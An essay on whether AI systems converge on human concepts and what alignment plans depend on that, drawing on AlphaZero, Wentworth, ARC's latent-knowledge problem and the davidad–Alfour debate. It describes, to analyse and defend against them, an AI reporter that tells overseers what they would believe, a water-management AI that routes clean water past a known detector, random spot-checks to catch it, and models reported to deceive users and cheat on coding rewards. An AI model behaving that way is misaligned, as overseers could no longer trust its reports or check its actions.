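AlphaZero had no human data to copy, so it is a useful test of whether a system that generates its own experience will still arrive at human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for more than a hundred human chess concepts in the system as it trained. They fitted simple formulas to predict each concept from AlphaZero's internal activity on about 100,000 positions from human games.

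Many human chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero as it trained. It first learned how much the pieces are worth, and by 128,000 training steps its values were close to those in beginners' books. King safety and piece mobility became important later. Random networks didn't show this pattern, so AlphaZero must have learned the concepts by playing.

Self-play probably led AlphaZero back to human concepts because it and human players have the same rules, board and goal, and anyone who loses a queen for nothing usually loses the game. Chess therefore shows that learners can converge without sharing game records, but not that they would if their senses or goals also differed.

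As AlphaZero got stronger, some of the agreement faded. After about 100,000 steps, its later layers became less useful for predicting a standard chess program's score for material, and its representation of threats also became less like that program's. McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. A stronger player may need finer distinctions than the human concepts provide, but the formulas could also have missed concepts that the network now encoded in a more complicated way.

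Separate training runs also developed different preferences. In one opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs chose the first about 90% of the time, and the other two chose the second just as often. A system that generates its own experience mostly encounters positions that its choices lead to, so a small early preference can determine what it becomes expert in. The same could happen wherever several conventions work equally well, such as driving on the left or the right.

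Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied. In early recorded games, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of first moves, a measure of their variety, was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 1.87 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about four moves. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible moves alike, which is 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to 2.86 bits, or about seven moves.

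Systems that run experiments in the physical world should depend less on convention than systems that only play against themselves. A robot that chooses where to point its camera can discover that friends and beautiful views are unrelated, even though they often appear together in people's photographs. If it can switch a lamp on and off, it can find out whether the lamp lights the room or a sensor in the room controls the lamp. Such experiments should make learners agree more about the facts, while removing any agreement that came only from shared human records.

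But a system may run far more experiments than people can follow. In the training that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero learned from 4,096 positions at each of a million steps, or about four billion positions. A person viewing one position every second, without sleeping, would need about 130 years to see them all. The grandmasters had a few dozen puzzles, chosen because they were easy to learn from.

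## What alignment plans can rest on conditional convergence

If people can follow only a small part of what an AI system learns, a plan for aligning it has to rely on the concepts they share with it. Researchers could do this in four ways: looking for a concept of human values inside a model, pointing a system's goal at that concept, applying what they have learned about one model to another, or getting a system to report what it knows in human terms. Each plan needs different overlaps in concepts, so a change in training can undermine one plan without affecting another.

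### Finding human values in a model of human data

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) asks whether a network trained only to predict would learn human values. In one sense, any good enough predictor of people must learn them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their choices, so it would contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to look. The harder question is whether a network would represent values in a form that people could locate, such as a direction in its internal activity.

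Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. No real network can track molecules, so it has to use summaries. Researchers had already found simple representations of trees in many image networks, and trees are as messy inside as people are. Wentworth expected networks to summarise people in a similar way, with values as one part of the summary, much as the branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree.

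He later endorsed a narrower claim, that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He gave this a probability of at least 85%, but was less sure about values themselves. Suppose a woman cares about an old forest and about her neighbours' jobs at the sawmill. A network could have clear concepts of forests and jobs without any compact representation of how she would weigh one against the other. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but developers who relied on it would still need another way to find out how people make such trade-offs.

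A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) argued that a good predictor would represent values too. A teacher can predict students' mistakes on a maths problem better if she knows the right answer. People often try, and mostly fail, to explain what they would want if they thought harder about it. A model could likewise predict those attempts better if it represented what people were trying to describe. Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs greatly from what they say they value, and that neither gives clear answers in unfamiliar circumstances. A good predictor would presumably learn both, and someone would have to choose between them.

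This plan needs data about people and a task that rewards predicting them, and language models get both from their initial training on human text. It doesn't need human senses, because people write a great deal about what they care about. A system trained only by self-play has no such data or task. AlphaZero rediscovered king safety in chess, for example, but representing promises would not have helped it play.

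### Pointing a goal at the concept

A system can represent human values without pursuing them, just as a fraudster can understand trust. Developers usually try to shape what a system pursues by training it on human feedback, but Wentworth pointed out that such feedback is only a proxy for what people value. If raters sometimes approve of answers that merely look right, their ratings fit both the concept of what people value and the concept of what raters approve of.

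In 2020, Wentworth hoped that if a system already had a concept of human values, crude feedback might lead it to use that concept, because doing so could be the easiest way to explain the ratings. The feedback would have to be good enough to favour values over unrelated goals, but too sparse or noisy to reveal the raters' quirks. Wentworth warned that there might be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success if the system did have a simple representation of values, and the whole path about a 10% chance, or perhaps half that in the long run. He thought the most likely failure was that people would keep a system because it looked as if it was working.

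Convergence can't solve this problem, because a capable learner with this data should acquire both concepts. Raters' approval is as regular and predictable as many other facts about people.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for more optimism because current AI systems have to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. Natural selection could not direct early humans toward reproductive fitness in this way, since they had no concept of it. The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

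Wentworth no longer counts on feedback, since he doesn't expect this style of training to point a system reliably at any goal its builders intend. In *The Plan*, he proposes instead to find the concept inside the system and redirect the system's search towards it. This avoids the raters' mistakes, but researchers have to recognise the concept first. As Wentworth admitted in *Alignment By Default*, they don't yet know what kind of mathematical object they are looking for.

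Both versions need more overlap than the first plan. The system's concept has to match the human one in situations that human data doesn't describe, and it has to survive later training. Human feedback helps with this in familiar situations. Long training on tasks that software can score, such as writing code that passes a test, could undo it, because the score doesn't depend on what people value. (Strong optimisation can also turn a small mismatch into a serious failure, but that is a separate risk.)

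### Carrying findings from one model to another

Understanding a large model's internals takes a lot of work, so interpretability researchers would like to reuse their findings in other models. Reuse depends on convergence between the two AI systems, and only indirectly on convergence with people.

The best evidence that findings carry over concerns simple features. Image networks of several designs develop units that detect edges and curves, whether they learn from pictures of objects or of places. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since such detectors efficiently describe small patches of an image. The evidence for complex features is thinner and may be biased. Researchers readily notice a unit that detects curves, but they may overlook one that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and such a unit may exist in only one network.

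For language models, one commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought that sparse autoencoders had settled the matter. In one model, they had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was related to features for Alcatraz, San Francisco and other bridges, much as a person would expect. Wentworth considered this weak evidence. So did the first author of an OpenAI study of GPT-4's features, who explained how easily researchers can mislabel a feature:

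- One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word. It actually responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop".
- The inputs that activate a feature most strongly may all fit a label while the weaker ones don't.
- Some features respond only in a certain context, such as financial news, but to seemingly random words within it.

The features also left out most of what the model had learned. An autoencoder with 16 million features preserved only enough of GPT-4's ability to predict text to match a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

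These problems matter for reuse because a mistaken label can appear to carry over to a new model. If two models each have a neuron that responds to "don't stop", a researcher who checks only the inputs that activate it most could wrongly conclude that both have a "stop neuron". A better test would specify in advance which inputs should and shouldn't activate the feature in the new model.

This plan needs the two models to have similar data, tasks and designs. Most large language models do, so findings about one are a reasonable starting point for another. A new design, or a switch from human text to sensor readings, would make the models less similar. Methods may carry over to such a model better than findings do. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features in a model of DNA, but a list of features from a language model won't help them name what they find.

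### Getting a system to report what it knows

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, described a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system may have inferred that a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Its owners want to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

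Two different reporters could get perfect marks in training. One translates what the system knows into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer. People can mark only the answers they can check, and the two reporters agree on those. If people sometimes mark a true answer as false because a camera has fooled them, the second reporter scores higher than the first.

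Convergence would make the honest reporter easier to learn, because if the system has a variable for where the diamond is, the reporter only has to read it off. ARC wanted a method that would work even without such a variable. A passage from its report, quoted in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes a case where people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI represents the world only as atoms. The reporter would then have to learn which of countless arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault.

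Later research has made some progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers could usually still find the right answer in the models' internal activity, even for questions harder than those used to train the classifiers. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew all the answers, and the models had learned about the subjects from human text. ARC turned to detecting when a familiar prediction has an unfamiliar cause. An alarm based on this needs less convergence than a reporter does, because it could warn the diamond's owners that the picture looks normal for an unusual reason without having to translate that reason.

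An honest reporter can be trained only if the system's senses and data overlap with people's. People must be able to check enough of the reporter's answers to train it, and the system's representations of facts they can't check must be similar to its representations of facts they can. Current training provides this overlap for many everyday facts, but would not if the important facts came from sensors that people lack or from experiments too numerous for people to follow.

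| Plan | Overlap it needs | Does current training provide it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a concept of human values | Data about people, and a task that rewards predicting them | Largely, through human text | Training mainly on self-play or on data without people |
| Point a goal at the concept | The same, plus agreement in the situations where the system will act | Partly, for familiar situations | Long training on scores that don't depend on human values |
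| Reuse interpretability findings | Similar data, tasks and designs in both models | Largely, among language models | A new design or a new kind of data |
| Get honest reports | Senses and data that let people check many of the answers | Partly, for everyday facts | Sensors people lack, or experiments they can't follow |

### Are shared observables enough?

These plans require people and AI systems to share only the concepts that people want a system to respect. Wentworth made a related point on AXRP, that people care about trousers, windows and trees, not about fluctuations in quantum fields. A system would have a hopeless task if it had to consider every goal that could be stated in terms of quantum fields, but it can ignore nearly all of them. The translation theorem also requires agreement only about the observables in question, so an AI could have thousands of unfamiliar concepts and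 still share our concept of trees.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* added that a system with no grasp of human concepts couldn't learn from our science books either. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which would take a long time. If it understood us well enough to read the books, it could probably understand what we value too. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, suggested that a system could pass a physics exam by predicting which answers the examiner would mark as correct, without using the examiner's concepts in its own reasoning. But predicting an examiner that well would be very hard without some model of what the examiner means.

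Developers can also influence whether the overlaps last by continuing to train systems on human data and testing whether the systems use human concepts. The plans then don't depend on every possible mind converging.

However, people care about outcomes that depend on things they can't observe. Radon, a colourless, odourless radioactive gas, caused lung cancer long before anyone could detect it. People who wanted a safe home wanted one without radon, although they had no concept of it. So "safe" can't just mean "safe as far as we can tell", and a system that learned the word from people's judgements could easily learn the wrong meaning.

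New data can also change which things belong together. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that when biologists learned to read genomes, ancestry became the most useful way to classify animals for most purposes, and whales fitted better with mammals than with fish. He thinks whales lie near the edge of both categories. A system told to protect "fish" might then stop protecting whales after learning more about them.

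A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expected powerful AI systems to converge on similar models of the world, but not on ours. On this view, human concepts work only up to a certain accuracy, and a system that needs far smaller errors has to use different concepts. It could still understand ours as a rough model that people use, as a physicist understands Newton's laws. It could then follow many human instructions, but might have to guess what people meant where the rough model gives no answer.

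Agreement that comes from training on human data lasts only as long as developers have reason to keep using that data. If self-generated data or a new design produced better systems, competition could push developers to switch. Those who rely on this agreement need to check it after each major change in training, because a successful test of the old system would be weak evidence about the new one.

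Shared observables are probably enough for instructions whose results people can check, which include much of what people ask of AI systems today. Shared observables are not enough when success depends on something people can't detect, as it easily could if the instructions concerned a water supply.

### A water supply with an extra sensor

Suppose an AI system manages a town's water. The system and its overseers can measure the water's chlorine, cloudiness and flow, and can see records from local clinics. Only the system has a sensor for Q, an unidentified by-product of water treatment. It can choose between two treatments that give the same readings on all the overseers' instruments, but the cheaper one produces much more Q.

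Some of the overseers' instructions carry over to the system much better than others:

| Instruction | Does the meaning carry over? | Can the overseers check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at least 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at every tap | Yes | Yes, with their own meters |
| Don't let the water make anyone ill this month | Yes, "ill" means the same to both | Mostly, from clinic records |
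| Don't let the water make anyone ill in the next 30 years | Yes | Not until it is too late |
| Keep the water clean | Only where clean and dirty water differ in ways people can detect | Only for those differences |
| Keep Q low | The overseers can't give this instruction, because they have no concept of Q | No |

"Keep the water clean" is the most troublesome. Suppose Q is harmful, and the overseers teach the system what "clean" means by labelling samples, but 1% of the samples they label clean are high in Q. The system's answers will conflict with those labels if it takes "clean" to mean "harmless", but never if it takes the word to mean "what the overseers would call clean".

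With 50 such samples, there is a 61% chance that none is high in Q, so the labels may fit both meanings equally well. With 500, that chance is below 1%, and the labels will almost certainly fit the wrong meaning better. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. This is why Wentworth thought feedback might have to be fairly crude to point a system at human values.

The overseers could instead tell the system to do whatever they would accept. A commenter on Wentworth's post explained that this works better when an overseer is present, because the overseer's real reaction settles the matter. Without an overseer there, the system has to rely on its own model of what people would accept. Another commenter replied that someone could always be present. That would help with cloudy water, but no overseer can react to Q. The system would have to predict what the overseers would think if they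 could detect Q, and nothing in their past behaviour directly shows this.

A more promising instruction is "Tell us whenever your sensors show a difference between two treatments that our instruments don't". It uses only concepts that people and the system share, such as sensors, differences and treatments. The overseers could then pay for the more expensive treatment until someone had studied Q. But this depends on the system reporting honestly, and the overseers couldn't tell whether it had left something out.

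Now suppose they buy a crude detector for Q. They can compare its readings with the system's, set a limit, and correct the labels from which the system learned the wrong meaning of "clean". They still need health studies to find out whether Q is harmful.

The detector doesn't have to run all the time. If the system breaks the limit on 5% of days and the detector catches 80% of violations, testing on 30 random days gives a 71% chance of catching at least one. Testing on 100 days raises this to 98%. These figures assume that the system can't predict when or where the tests will happen. If it knew which pipe held the detector, it could send low-Q water through that pipe and the rest to the town, fooling the overseers as the photograph of the diamond would. The overseers would do better to test taps chosen at random.

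The detector lets the overseers, as well as the system, observe Q. It would not detect the next unknown by-product, so the overseers would still need the instruction to report differences.

### Yudkowsky's doubts and Wentworth's account of them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a prominent sceptic of alignment plans of this kind. In 2022, he wrote that an AI doesn't think with human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tried to trace most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this one belief.

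Wentworth argued that if Yudkowsky is right, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system. The system then couldn't reliably follow instructions or pursue human values. If it had a goal of keeping humans around, it might replace them with something that took fewer resources and still fitted its own concept of "human". Interpretability would provide only rough correlations that might fail in new situations. Wentworth said that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gave Yudkowsky's view on this point a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

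Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his 2022 statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less agreement on concepts about actions, and least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. For example, a system with no experience of effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) are both heavily reflective.

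Some human values are reflective, in that people care about their own happiness and pain and want some control over their own futures. But one commenter argued that we could study an alien species and learn what it values, or what it finds easy to understand, without sharing its make-up.

Wentworth replied along similar lines about a year and a half after the post. He wrote that an AI might well use the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but wouldn't apply it to itself as a person would. People could still use such a concept for alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically. He also questioned whether corrigibility is reflective. He suggested that there may be facts about what any agent that makes mistakes would do when building a powerful assistant, and that another system could learn those facts without resembling the agent. In any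 case, he would first use a strong AI for science and engineering, which require few reflective concepts.

Wentworth's account of the disagreement is probably too simple. Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed more about whether machine learning can point a system at a chosen goal, even with a good translation, but Wentworth replied that he also doubted it could. One commenter said that Yudkowsky expects a smart AI to understand human values and thinks the hard part is making it care about them. Another, who used to work at MIRI, remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two about translation, because a concept like the carbon atoms in a diamond should stay stable as a system learns more.

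Reflective concepts complicate the comparison of data, tasks, scale and senses, because two learners could match on all four and still differ in what they find easy or painful. Wentworth answers that data about people can make up for this difference, which is plausible for a system that has to predict people. A system that no longer had to predict people would have less reason to keep those concepts.

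### Is "good" a natural abstraction?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what language models have learned about goodness. Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people believe has found a general concept of good. Kulveit doesn't know whether that concept is natural or convergent only under particular conditions. If it is natural, handing more decisions to AI systems is safer than it seems, and retraining them might even do harm by pulling them towards narrower human aims. If its convergence is conditional, the concept could match ours in a very large number of cases and still fail when a lot depends on it. More reinforcement learning would then be riskier, and handing over control would be a worse idea.

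Several replies favoured the conditional view. One commenter guessed that different kinds of agent will not reliably converge on "good" as humans know it, but allowed that the concept might be natural for a system trying to predict people. Another argued that human moral instincts evolved to suit intelligent primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so all human cultures might share a concept of good that intelligent social insects would lack. A third objected that instincts and concepts are different things, since people have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism but are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. This objection shows that a learner can have a moral concept without the matching instinct, but not that it would form the concept without any data about creatures like us.

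David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, makes the most detailed case for a natural concept of goodness in *Dialogue* (davidad and Alfour, 2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, who advocates slowing AI progress. Davidad believes that models crossed a threshold somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and grasped what it means to be good instead of merely copying human values. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them, including goodness, by finding more coherent explanations.

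Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered such a concept. If they had, he said, the concept should help settle questions about abortion, the genetic selection of embryos, or how to design a better constitution. But models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. He thinks models can more easily learn what people believe about goodness than what goodness is.

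Much of their disagreement was about evidence. Davidad relied largely on his long experience of talking to models, and thought people with more than 1,000 hours of it could judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objected that this much conversation changes the person, so that the models' answers start to seem right. Davidad accepted that it does, and said he would have avoided language models if his only aim had been to protect his judgement. This makes his impressions weak evidence for anyone else, although they could still be correct.

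They also argued about what slow moral progress shows. Davidad compared goodness to integration, arguing that a concept can be natural long before people can state it. People could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour answered that if goodness were a natural concept, people should by now have a standard definition of it and have solved whole classes of moral problems. Davidad pointed to the rule of law and the rights to life and property as partial successes, but Alfour thought these had too many exceptions to count. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032, though not everyone will know it by then.

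Davidad and Kulveit agree that current models often deceive their users. Davidad blames reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which he thinks rewarded cheating, and hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models. He distinguishes between grasping a concept and acting on it reliably, just as a student can understand calculus and still make mistakes in an exam. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, because bad behaviour no longer counts clearly against it. The distinction also fits Kulveit's worry that a change in training can spoil a model's apparent goodness.

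A model might have learned several moral outlooks and present the dominant one as goodness itself. One commenter proposed testing for this by comparing a model's moral answers across languages. The commenter reported that some versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian, and sometimes repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. A model that relied on one concept of good should give much the same moral judgement in every language, at least when the facts are the same. But consistency wouldn't prove that the concept was natural, since training could also teach a model to apply one culture's views everywhere.

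Davidad's theory of how models learn goodness begins with human concepts, so today's models can't show whether human data is necessary. A better test would follow models as they learn more from their own experience and less from people. Davidad expects systems that improve themselves to converge on natural abstractions more successfully with less human interference. If he is right, separately trained models should increasingly agree on new moral questions, and people who think those questions through should tend to accept the models' reasons. If models converge on "good" only under human-like conditions, their judgements should drift away from ours, and perhaps from one another's, as less of their training comes from people.
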